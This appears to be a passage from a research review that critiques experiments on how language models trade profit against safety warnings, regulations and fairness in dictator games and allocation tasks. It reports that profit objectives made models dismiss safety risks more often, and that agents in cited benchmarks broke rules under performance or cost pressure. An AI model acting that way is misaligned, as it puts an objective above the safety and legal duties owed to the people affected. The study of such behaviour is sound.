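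A low starting rate could also hide an effect of the safety objective. The p-values in the table imply that about 20% of baseline judgements were risk-dismissing, so the rate could fall by only about 20 points. The profit objective raised the log-odds of a risk-dismissing judgement by about 0.46. An equal decrease would have lowered the rate to about 13%, and the data narrowly exclude a fall that large. But if nearly all the baseline's risk-dismissing judgements came from one document, the same decrease in log-odds would have lowered the average rate by only about 4 points, which the data don't exclude. The safety objective could also have turned neutral answers into conservative ones, a change that the risk-dismissing rate doesn't measure.

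The effect of "reasonable diligence" is harder to explain on So's account. The phrase ordinarily means taking care, yet it shifted the models about as much as profit did. The paper counts it among the profit-serving objectives and elsewhere calls it "fiduciary diligence", which suggests a duty to the company's owners. The word "reasonable" may also matter, since a reasonable reviewer might accept an expert's assurance and leave the board alone. It is hard to choose between these readings because the paper gives only short labels for the objectives, not the full sentences.

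Another possibility is that any added objective makes a model more permissive, perhaps because the model then pays less attention to the company policies. The safety objective may also have had this effect, but its cautious content cancelled it out. An objective unrelated to profit or safety, such as "write clearly", would test this, but the study doesn't include one. The most neutral objective it includes, "sound business judgment", raised the rate by 7.2 points.

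Addressing the dispute over obedience requires a different experimental design. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) has two versions of each of its 40 scenarios. One directly mandates an outcome, and the other only puts the model under pressure from a performance target. Failures in the second version are harder to attribute to obedience. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports that models broke rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases, depending on the model, when nobody in its simulated businesses had asked them to.

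So's broader point holds despite this dispute. A company that writes "maximize profitability" probably doesn't intend to receive fewer safety warnings, even if withholding them is consistent with a fair reading of the instruction.

### How far three documents can go

Fifty repetitions give a precise rate for each document, but they can't show how models would respond to other documents. In So's main experiment, the result may rest largely on one of the three. Each document has equal weight, so an average shift of 6.8 points means that the three shifts add up to about 20. The near-miss document contributed only 1.0, and So describes the shift on the bathroom cleaner as muted. Most of the total therefore probably comes from the document about workplace accidents. (Escalation was less concentrated, since recommendations to tell the board fell by 10.5 points on the near-miss document.)

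According to So, the shift on the bathroom cleaner was muted because its baseline rate was already near the ceiling. This is hard to reconcile with the overall baseline of about 18%. Even if the other two documents never produced a risk-dismissing judgement, the baseline rate for the bathroom cleaner would be at most 54%.

A separate study of five other industries makes the general finding more credible. The profit mandate increased risk-dismissing judgements in all five, with increases ranging from 5.8 percentage points in healthcare to 20.0 in merger advice, and the average rate rose from 53.8% to 65.8%. This 12-point increase is nearly twice that in the main experiment, mostly because the starting rates differed. In log-odds, the shifts are closer, at 0.50 here and 0.41 in the main experiment's simpler regression. Together, the eight scenarios support the claim that a profit objective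 can make some models more likely to dismiss ambiguous warnings, but they don't show how large the effect is in business documents generally.

Experiments with a forced choice can miss shifts of this size. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) gave models 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that favoured profit, efficiency or competitive position and another that favoured a value such as safety, honesty or fairness. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must decide whether to halt production. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second kind of option in every baseline run. When Park added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, the majority choice reversed in 25% of cases for GPT-5 mini and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but never in a case about physical safety.

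These results don't contradict So's. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini still chose physical safety in 96% of runs on average, a fall of 4 percentage points but far from a reversal. Both models started at 100%, so their preference for safety could also have weakened considerably before any run showed it. Park also draws a different lesson than So does, treating a model that won't change its recommendation as a problem for the organisation using it.

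A more explicit cost policy can have a much larger effect. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a printer toner supplier. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, and suppliers with the relevant certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the system prompt included a board policy making cost efficiency the company's "top operational priority", five of the models chose a certified supplier in 0% to 4% of runs. But the policy also stated that an expected fine should not stop a purchase if complying would cost more. This came close to an instruction to break the rule, unlike any of So's mandates.

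### One saving, two descriptions

All of these experiments change the model's objective or its circumstances. They don't test whether a model would judge the same saving differently if the prompt called it "cutting corners" instead of "cost savings", as in the example of the factory's second inspection. Researchers have discussed this contrast, but no known experiment describes the same saving to language models in both neutral and condemning terms.

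Some studies of moral judgement are similar but add new content. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds clauses that state the benefit of breaking a rule, such as preventing "greater loss of life", or describe the suffering that breaking it would relieve. A model that changes its judgement after reading such a clause may be responding to a new reason.

The nearest test of wording comes from the toner experiment, where Okamoto and colleagues kept the sum and the chance of an audit the same but changed the name of the payment. When an audit was "possible" and the payment was $4,800, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier at these rates:

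| Name of the payment | Certified supplier chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine | 64 |
| Surcharge | 60 |
| Penalty | 48 |
| Fee | 44 |
| Charge | 28 |

Okamoto and colleagues suggest that market words make the payment look like a price for permission, while legal words make it look like a punishment. The low rate for "charge" fits this explanation, but "surcharge" is also a market word and its rate was almost as high as that for "fine". Each rate comes from only about 25 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 80% for "fine" and from about 14% to 48% for "charge".

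The words also don't mean exactly the same thing. A fine normally implies that the buyer broke a rule, while a charge may just be part of the cost. A difference in the model's answers could therefore reflect a sensible reading of the law. The phrase "cutting corners" raises the same problem.

There is more evidence about people. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) reviews experiments in which only the labels changed. People cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, when it was called the "Community game" than when it was called the "Wall Street game". In another experiment, people could turn down a low offer of money at a cost to both sides. They turned it down more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" rather than "reducing the proposer's payoff".

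*The power of moral words* (2019) found a similar effect when people decided how to divide money. It proposes that people compare how good the generous action sounds with how bad the selfish one does, and are generous only when the difference outweighs the cost. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, argue more generally that theories of choice should let preferences depend on how actions are described as well as on their outcomes.

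These findings make it plausible that the phrase "cutting corners" affects language models, but they don't show how large the effect would be. The toner experiment suggests that the size would depend on how evenly balanced the decision already is. When an audit was "likely" and the payment was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier in 91% or 92% of runs, whatever the prompt called the payment.

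## Dividing money: player or adviser, disguised tasks and personas

The toner experiment set cost against a regulation. The dictator game, an economics experiment, measures how a player weighs its own payoff against equality. One player, the dictator, divides a fixed sum of money with a second player who has no say. Every division has the same total, so offering nothing is selfish but no more efficient than any other offer. The game therefore can't show whether the dictator would accept less equality to produce more in total.

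People gave away about 28% of the pot on average, according to a review of human studies cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025). *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested ten language models on the game. All ten are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Eight are small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick have about 109 and 400 billion.

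### Player or adviser

In this version, player A offers player B a proportion *p* of the pot. If B accepts, B receives that share and A keeps the rest. If B refuses, A keeps everything. A refusal can't hurt A, so if A wants only money, A should offer nothing.

Cook and colleagues described the game from three perspectives. In the first-person prompt, they told the model that the pot "must be divided between us" and asked what it would offer the user. In the third-person prompt, they described players A and B and told the model that it was A. In the adviser prompt, they gave the same description but asked the model to help A decide. They also varied the size of the pot and whether the model had to give a reason. They collected 120 answers per model and used a regression to estimate the effect of each change separately. The table gives the estimated offers, as a percentage of the pot, when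 the model gives no reason.

| Model | As adviser | As player, first person | As player, third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8 | 15.9 | 43.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7 | 29.2 | 51.2 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5 | 34.2 | 46.6 |
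| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
| Phi 4 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 44.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3 | 50.9 | 54.0 |

As an adviser, Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the pot. When the third-person prompt made it player A, it offered about 43 percentage points more. Llama 4 Scout's offer changed by the same amount, while Gemma 3 offered nothing from any of the three perspectives.

Cook and colleagues conclude that the role a model plays may strongly influence its behavior. But the adviser prompt in their appendix also includes a reminder that A's objective is "to get the highest possible number of points", and neither player prompt includes a goal. The adviser prompt therefore changes the instructions as well as the role, and a model that recommends 1% may be pursuing the goal it was given. The results for Phi 4 and OLMo 2 are more surprising, because as advisers they recommended giving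 away half the pot despite that goal.

The two player prompts make a fairer comparison, since neither states a goal. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 28 points more in the third person than in the first, while Llama 4 Maverick offered 18 points less. The recipient, player B, also changes from the user in the first-person prompt to a stranger in the third-person one. Being kinder to the user could explain Maverick's answers but not Mistral's. The effect is large for some models, and its direction varies between models.

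A second game, the pie game, tested whether the models follow the rules. A divides the pot in two and B chooses which part to take, so an even split is best for both a selfish player and a fair one. As advisers, the eight models tested proposed between 49% and 60%, and changing the perspective moved this by about 4 points at most. Gemma 3 offered about half here and nothing in the dictator game, so it must have responded to the difference in rules. OLMo 2 offered about half in both games, so its results don't show whether it followed the rules or would answer "half" to any question about sharing.

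### Putting a number on dislike of inequality

Cook and colleagues used the offers to estimate how much each model dislikes inequality. They adapted a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which the value of offering a proportion *p* is

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − *α* · max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − *β* · max(2*p* − 1, 0).

The first term is the share the dictator keeps. The second subtracts a penalty, scaled by *α*, for being ahead of the other player. The third subtracts a penalty, scaled by *β*, for being behind. At most one penalty applies to any offer, and neither applies to an even split.

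Suppose the pot is $100 and *α* is 0.3. Keeping everything is worth 100 − 30 = 70, while an even split is worth 50, so the dictator keeps everything. If *α* is 0.8, keeping everything is worth 20 and the dictator splits evenly. In general, keeping everything is worth 1 − *α* of the pot and an even split is worth 0.5 of it, so the even split is worth more only when *α* exceeds 0.5.

The paper reports its estimates as natural logarithms. For Phi 4, the logarithm of *α* is 0.394, which makes *α* about 1.48. For people, Cook and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) and give a logarithm of −0.86, which makes *α* about 0.42. Because the two values of *α* are on opposite sides of 0.5, Phi 4 should split the pot evenly, while a person with the average coefficient should keep it all.

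However, the human figure seems to be the wrong one. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) found average inequality aversion of 0.426 for being behind and 0.290 for being ahead. Economists usually write *α* for being behind, but Cook and colleagues' formula uses it for being ahead, so the matching human figure is 0.290. A later version, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, raises it to 0.331. Both values are below 0.5, so the predicted choices stay the same.

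The average also hides large differences between people. In Fehr and Schmidt's original calibration, 40% of people had a coefficient of 0.6 for being ahead, and the rest had 0.25 or less. Under the formula, the 40% would split the money evenly and the others would keep everything, so the average gift would be 20%. Nobody would actually give 20%, because any offer between nothing and half scores worse than one of those two extremes.

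To account for such in-between offers, Cook and colleagues add random variation, whose size is set by a third parameter, *λ*. This makes it impossible to determine all three parameters from the offers, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. Below an even split, the value of an offer rises at the rate 2*α* − 1, and above it, the value falls at the rate 1 + 2*β*. The predicted offers depend only on these two rates divided by *λ*. Phi 4's estimates are about 1.48 for *α*, 1.82 for *β* and 0.31 for *λ*, but values of about 0.99, 0.66 and 0.16 predict the same offers.

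The data can therefore show that Phi 4's *α* is above 0.5, because its offers cluster near half and not near zero, but they can't show that it is 1.48. An *α* above 1 would also be strange, because it would mean that Phi 4 would rather destroy the money than keep it all. At 1.48, keeping the whole $100 would be worth 100 − 148 = −48 to it. Cook and colleagues never gave the models the option of destroying the money. Their claim that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are holds only in a weaker form, which is that most have an *α* above 0.5 and the average person doesn't.

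They also argue that the formula explains the models' behavior well because *λ* is small. But with Phi 4's estimates, and offers in steps of 10% of the pot, the formula predicts an exact even split in only about 42% of answers, so it still treats much of the choice as random.

### The same division as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues next disguised the dictator game, a technique they call prompt masking. In one disguise, a user has brought home Japanese yen and can exchange them for, say, $500. An acquaintance wants to buy the yen, and the user can offer a discount of *p*. If the acquaintance refuses, the user exchanges the yen for the full $500. The amounts match those in the original game, and the user again earns most by offering nothing. In another disguise, a foreign-exchange trader offers a discount to an institutional buyer, and in a third, a landlord decides whether to reduce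 a tenant's rent.

These prompts ask for advice, so the adviser version of the dictator game is the right comparison. The estimated offers, again in percent and with no reason given, were:

| Model | Dictator game, as adviser | Yen for an acquaintance | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8 | 16.3 | 22.5 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5 | 12.6 | 25.8 |
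| Phi 4 | 52.3 | 53.1 | 16.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3 | 38.5 | 21.6 |

The disguises usually lowered the offer, and did so in both versions for OLMo 2 and the two Phi 4 reasoning models. But Phi 4 still recommended a discount of about half on the yen, and Gemma 3 became more generous when advising the landlord. Offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero in the currency versions. Scout's fall was large only relative to the roughly 45% it had offered as a player, since as an adviser it had recommended just 1% even without the disguise.

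Cook and colleagues chose the disguises partly to increase social distance, which makes people less generous. In a direct test, the yen prompt replaced the acquaintance with the user's best friend. No model's offer changed by more than about 2 points, so social distance probably didn't lower the offers.

A disguise that preserves the payoffs still changes who owns the money, so it does not restate the same task. In the dictator game, two people must divide a pot that neither has earned. The currency trader already owns the position, and a discount would be a gift to an institution. Someone who always shares windfalls equally could refuse that discount without changing their values. One of the rent prompts takes the tenant's side and asks what reduction the landlord is likely to offer, which is a different question because it calls for a prediction.

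Some of the fall may still come from hiding the game's identity. Cook and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that the disguises seemed to steer the models away from the academic literature on dictator games. To separate this from the effect of ownership, an experiment would need a disguise in which two people still share an unearned sum.

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more systematic test. The method is to describe the same game in many ways, fit a statistical model to a language model's choices under some of the descriptions, and check how well it predicts the choices under a description not used in the fitting. A language model whose generosity depends on the description would fail this test even if it answered consistently within each one.

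### Sixty synthetic people

Personas had less effect than disguises. Cook and colleagues drew 60 profiles from Nemotron-Personas, a set of fictional Americans that NVIDIA generated to match the country's demographics. One profile describes Kayla, a married 54-year-old secretary with Southern charm and an occasional competitive streak. The researchers told the model to think like the person in the profile and then gave it the first-person dictator game. They varied the wording of the instruction, placed the profile either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models.

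The persona and its position in the prompt together explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, compared with 1% to 6% for the other six models. Gemma 3 offered nothing without a persona. It usually offered something when it had one, but it offered less if the persona had studied business, education, or a science or technology subject.

Cook and colleagues argue that most models adopt the persona's voice but keep their own preference for an even split. When Mistral Small 3.1 played Kathleen, an accountant with a graduate degree, it offered 45%, much the same as without a persona, but gave a new reason, citing an accountant's respect for fairness and balance.

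The profiles also gave the models little reason to change. Kayla's being a secretary in her fifties doesn't imply how much of a windfall she would share, whereas the currency disguise strongly implies that a trader should sell at full price. (The next section covers personas that come with an explicit view of fairness.) Cook and colleagues also report finding their disguises by "substantial trial and error", while they sampled the personas from a ready-made set. Disguises selected for their effect would probably have a larger effect than profiles not selected for generosity or greed.

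The percentages also measure only the differences between personas. If all 60 profiles had raised a model's offer by the same 20 points, they would have explained none of the variation. So the test shows that most of these models make similar offers whichever ordinary person they play, but it doesn't measure how much playing any persona changes their offers.

### Structured and malleable

Cook and colleagues conclude that the models have structured preferences but that prompts can shift them. The claim that prompts shift them is well supported, although some of their prompts changed the goal or the facts as well as the wording. The evidence for structure is weaker and rests largely on the finding that models offered the same proportion whatever the size of the pot, as a dictator following Fehr and Schmidt's formula would.

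The models answered with a proportion between 0 and 1, so they could ignore the size of the pot. A model that always wrote 0.5 would pass this test without weighing anything. The regression table also shows the effect of each extra dollar as 0.000. A true effect of 0.0004 per dollar would round to the same figure, yet it would raise the offer in a $500 pot by 20 percentage points. For OLMo 2 and Llama 4 Scout, the effect was statistically detectable even though it rounded to 0.000.

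Other models were less stable in tests. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten models, most of them proprietary, pots of 20 to 200,000 rupees and asked how many rupees they would give away. In four of the models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the share given away rose and fell unevenly with the size of the pot. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing at any size, but the prompt included a statement that the smallest possible gift would leave the dictator with the most money.

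Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models with ten neutral wordings of the game. Most models typically split evenly, and Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 rarely did anything else. Gemini 2.0 Flash varied far more. It became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous, and it gave away much more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". Adding the long system prompt of DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous with the same $10. Several models also often gave away more than half. If *α* and *β* are positive, Fehr and Schmidt's formula can explain this only as noise.

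A better argument for structure comes from an experiment that altered the models' internal activity. Cook and colleagues recorded how a model's activity differed between prompts that called it "fair and equitable" and prompts that called it "rationally optimizing". They then added or subtracted this difference, known as a control vector, while the model played. All the prompts used to build the vector described the currency trade, but the vector also changed offers in the ordinary dictator game, moving them towards half in one direction and towards zero in the other. At extreme strength, it made even Gemma 3 share. Something in these models therefore connects the currency trade with the dictator game, though it may be only the general idea of acting fairly and not a fixed weight on equality.

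The same models were less consistent in a patience task, where they accepted or rejected a series of offers. Cook and colleagues estimated each model's patience on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt described a worker considering jobs instead of an investor selling an asset, the estimate rose by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and fell by 0.38 for Phi 4.

The models might split the money evenly because they recognise a textbook game, even if they have no dislike of inequality. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by recalling from game theory that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is true of the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here a refusal would have given Phi 4 the whole pot. Gemma 3 made the same mistake in defending its selfish offers: "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." Phi 4's generous offer may have come from recalling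 how people play the ultimatum game, and Gemma 3's selfish offers from recalling the optimal strategy in theory.

The confusion is easy to make in this version because player B can refuse an offer, which is impossible in the usual dictator game. If Phi 4 chose its offers to avoid a refusal, they don't measure aversion to inequality. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found something similar in the ultimatum game itself, where language models' seemingly altruistic offers reflected the risk of rejection.

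Cook and colleagues acknowledge that prior knowledge may confound their results, but they don't try to separate it from preference. One way to separate them is to change the payoffs so that the remembered answer is a bad one. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a player who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game receives 40 points instead of nothing. A player who wants points should then reject an offer of 37, while one repeating the textbook advice to take any positive offer would accept it. The dictator game needs a similar change, such as tripling each dollar given away before it reaches the other player. The total payout would depend on how much the player gives, so the game could then test efficiency.

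## Allocating goods and work among other people

Three studies set efficiency against equality by making the model a third party that allocates goods or work among others. The recipients value the goods differently, or do the work more or less well, so an unequal allocation can produce more in total, unlike in the usual dictator game. In most of these tests, the model has no share of its own. (The next section covers models that judge their own share, and the one after it covers patients.)

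### Four ways to divide three goods

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three goods and two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. A share is worth the sum of its goods' values, and a good may go to nobody.

| Division | Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Total | Gini |
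|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 1 and 3 | 2 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 0.17 |
| Best for the worst-off | 1 | 2 and 3 | 45 | 65 | 110 | 0.09 |
| Envy-free | 1 | 2 | 45 | 40 | 85 | 0.03 |
| Equal | 3 | 1 | 35 | 35 | 70 | 0 |

Efficiency here can mean Pareto optimality or, more strictly, the largest total value. A division is Pareto optimal if no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The divisions in the first two rows are Pareto optimal, but those in the last two waste a good. Only the division in the first row has the largest total value.

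A division is equitable if everyone values their own share equally or, if that is impossible, if the gap between the best-off and the worst-off is as small as possible. It is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. An equitable division can still cause envy. In the last row, for example, Ann holds a good she values at 35 and would rather have Ben's, which she values at 45.

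The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. For *n* people with amounts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and an average of *m*, it equals

Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*m*).

For 80 and 40, the sum includes the difference of 40 twice, so the coefficient is 80 / (2 × 4 × 60), or about 0.17.

Equality requires a large sacrifice in this example. Ann and Ben would both be better off under any other row, so a person who picks the equal division makes both of them worse off to close the gap between them.

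### What people and models called fairest

Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems, and the human answers to them, from a 2007 questionnaire study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. Each problem has two or three people and three to six goods, and three of the problems also include some money. The researchers asked four models for the fairest allocation, 100 times per problem. The table gives the percentage of answers that met each standard (one answer can meet several).

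| | Pareto optimal | Largest total | Envy-free | Equitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45.8 | 12.4 | 43.8 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 24.3 | 40.9 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.1 | 17.0 | 51.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.0 | 36.2 | 25.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.7 | 16.8 | 38.6 | 7.9 |

Three of the four models returned Pareto-optimal allocations more often than people did, and all four returned equitable ones much less often. Hosseini and Khanna conclude that the models put efficiency ahead of fairness. Their conclusion fits Llama best. Claude's answers were envy-free more often than people's, and over a quarter of Gemini's were neither fair nor efficient by any of the study's standards.

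How much recipients lose under an equal division also matters. In nine of the ten problems, another division would make at least one person better off than the equitable one and nobody worse off. In one of them, 32.6% of people chose a division worth 45 to each of three recipients, while 28.1% chose one worth 48, 60 and 52. GPT-4o returned the equal division once in 100 runs, and the other models never did. The most common answer from GPT-4o and Claude was the 48, 60 and 52 division, which is better for all three recipients and envy-free. Llama's most common answer was worth 48, 20 and 97, which leaves one person worse off in exchange for a larger total. Describing both answers simply as a preference for efficiency would be misleading.

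The tenth problem is a better test because its equal division is Pareto optimal. Each of three people gets one good, and the person whose good is worth least also gets all five units of money, which brings everyone to 45. The total is 135 out of a possible 140. Human participants chose this division 55.1% of the time, GPT-4o 8%, Gemini 2%, and Claude and Llama never.

The models' answers depended on the request for fairness. Hosseini and Khanna also asked for "an allocation" or the "most desirable" one instead of a fair one. In the three problems where only one division gives the largest total, every model then chose that division most often. This prompt changed the instruction itself, and the result suggests that these models maximise the total unless instructed otherwise.

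### Finding an equal division and recognising one

A model may fail to return an equal division because it doesn't value equality or because it can't find such a division. To steer the models, Hosseini and Khanna gave them either a persona that "cares" about a standard or an explicit objective to meet it. Unlike the secretary and the accountant in the dictator game, these personas include a view of fairness. The table gives the percentage of answers that met the assigned standard, averaged over the three problems the researchers used for both goals.

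| Model | Equal, as objective | Equal, as persona | Largest total, as objective | Largest total, as persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 23 | 55 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 4 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 5 | 76 | 75 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 1 | 64 | 70 |

The choice of standard mattered much more than whether it was given as a persona or an objective, which made little difference. Claude maximised the total almost every time and rarely divided it equally, even when instructed to.

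A natural explanation is that dividing goods equally is harder than maximising the total. To maximise the total, a model only has to take the goods one at a time and give each to the person who values it most. To divide them equally, it has to add up each person's whole share and search among combinations. With six goods and three people, there are 4,096 possible allocations, since each good can go to any of the three or to nobody. When told to equalise in that problem, GPT-4o succeeded in 3 of 100 runs and the other models in none. In their written explanations, the models also describe giving goods one by one to people who value them highly, and they often compare values incorrectly.

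Models that choose from a menu of allocations don't have to find one themselves. Hosseini and Khanna gave the models menus of four or five allocations for five problems, mostly the ones people had proposed most often, and again asked for the fairest. GPT-4o picked the equal division in more than 60% of runs on every problem. Claude picked it in more than 70%, except in the problem with money. On the six-good problem, where neither model could reliably produce the equal division itself, both selected it in over 80% of runs. The paper lists the equal division first in three problems and second in two. If the prompts kept that order, a habit of picking the first option can't explain the result.

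The low rate of equal divisions by GPT-4o and Claude in the original task therefore mostly reflects the task's difficulty. Gemini picked the equal division from the menu in less than 2% of runs and Llama in less than 1%, and Gemini usually chose the division with the largest total. These two models may give equality little weight, or they may have miscalculated what each option was worth.

The menu results don't show that GPT-4o and Claude share people's values either. In the six-good problem, only 9.3% of people proposed the equal division, worth 45 to each recipient. Half of them proposed one worth 52, 48 and 51, which is better for everyone and was also on the menu. Hosseini and Khanna describe the menu choices as closer to human preferences, but here the two models went from choosing equality too rarely to choosing it far more often than people did. (The people worked without a menu,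 so the comparison is imperfect.)

A second kind of menu contained only unequal options. In one problem, GPT-4o chose the option with the smallest gap in 89% of runs, while Gemini chose the one with the largest in 93%. The paper lists these options from the smallest gap to the largest. If the prompts used the same order, a preference for the first or last position could have caused much of this difference.

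The text accompanying the options also changed the models' choices. When Hosseini and Khanna added the share of people who had proposed each option, the most frequent choice of Claude, Gemini and Llama changed in two of the five problems. When they then added explanations of which fairness standards each option met, Llama's most frequent choice switched from an unequal division to the equal one in four problems. Hosseini and Khanna suspect that the model was influenced by keywords such as "equitable". If so, the label affected its choice more than the division itself did.

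All four models date from 2024. Newer models are much better at arithmetic and search, so they could probably find the equal divisions, and their answers would be better evidence of what they prefer. But someone who uses a model to allocate things still needs to know what it produces unaided, whatever the reason for its failures.

### A mayor with twelve workers

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 newer models on a longer task. Each model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns jobs to twelve members, who earn a commission for every job, whether or not they do it successfully. The members are smaller language models, and the jobs are mathematics problems and questions that require several facts. The benchmark has 63 sequences of 50 jobs. Shi and colleagues grouped the jobs so that the same members tend to do well throughout a sequence, which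 keeps efficiency and equality in conflict.

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of jobs each member receives. Efficiency is the return on investment, which is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost of producing them. The leaderboard ranks models by the product of the two. The table compares six of the models with three simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return on investment |
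|---|---|---|
| Rule: member with the fewest jobs | 0.959 | 38.9 |
| Rule: random member | 0.817 | 33.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.637 | 47.6 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.9 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.415 | 44.3 |
| Rule: members with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.2 |

If five of the twelve members shared all the work equally and the other seven got none, equality would be 0.417, about the same as under GPT-5 (high).

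All 20 models distributed work less equally than random assignment and got a higher return. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning they put total output first. The prompt told the mayor to assign work "fairly and efficiently", and the model saw the current return and Gini coefficient after every assignment.

But a preference for output explains only part of the inequality. Even the best-performing model achieved little more than half the return of a simple rule that favours the members with the best returns. GPT-5 (high) produced the most inequality of the 20 models and had the second-lowest return. Shi and colleagues attribute some of this to the members' profiles, which list test scores before any work begins. The number of jobs GPT-5 (high) gave each member had a correlation of 0.80 with those scores, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3.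 A model that gives more weight to profiles than to actual results creates inequality without gaining much output, which is closer to poor judgement than to utilitarianism.

The townspeople's profiles have columns named after well-known AI benchmarks, and the caption refers to "the model's ability" to follow instructions. An allocator could easily infer that the townspeople are language models, and it might then have little reason to share the work fairly. The leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of how the allocating models would treat human workers.

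Shi and colleagues also limited how much nine of the models could write before each assignment. When the models could write only one sentence, the Gini coefficient rose for eight of the nine, and by about 0.08 on average across all nine. The detailed table's headings appear to be misplaced, but its columns match the Gini coefficients and returns reported elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3's equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.42 in the table, or 0.45 in the text.

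Shi and colleagues summarise this as "Think less, then more utilitarian." The fall in equality supports "think less" better than it supports "more utilitarian." If the models had become more utilitarian, returns should have risen, but they rose for five models and fell for four. Hunyuan-TurboS's allocations became much less equal while its return dropped from 69.5 to 46.9. A simpler reading is that with less room to reason, the models kept choosing the same few members, whether or not those members gave good returns.

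A final test added social pressure for equality to the system prompt of ten models. The average changes were:

| Added wording | Change in equality | Change in return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for an equal distribution | +0.08 | −7.3 |
| Penalty for high inequality | +0.08 | −6.3 |
| Evidence and appeals to social norms | +0.03 | −2.7 |
| Fairness as a value in itself | +0.02 | −1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 changed most under the threatened penalty, with its equality score rising by 0.23 and its return falling by 17.9. All four additions change the instructions, so some shift is unsurprising. The effect of limiting answer length is more worrying, because the limit didn't mention fairness but moved equality about as far on average as a threat did.

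### The same valuations in a different layout

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro divide goods in thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and fifteen goods. They told the models to return only the allocation, without reasoning.

Since an envy-free division may not exist, the study mainly uses a weaker standard called envy-freeness up to one good. This standard allows a person to envy someone else's share only if removing a single good from that share would end the envy. A score of 35% means that the worst-placed person values their own share at 35% of someone else's share with its best good removed.

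When asked simply to be fair, the models averaged 35% (GPT-4o), 36% (Claude) and 17% (Gemini) on this fairness measure, and reached 92% to 94% of the largest possible total value. A standard algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values scored 100% on fairness and reached 86% of the largest total, so the models' allocations were 6 to 8 points higher on total value but 64 to 83 points lower on fairness.

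Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for this failure than for the failure to find equal divisions, because letting people take turns picking their favourite remaining good always meets the standard. Cookson and colleagues also tested the difficulty directly with two prompts. One defined the standard as a criterion of fairness for allocating goods, and the other posed the same requirement as a mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness or allocation.

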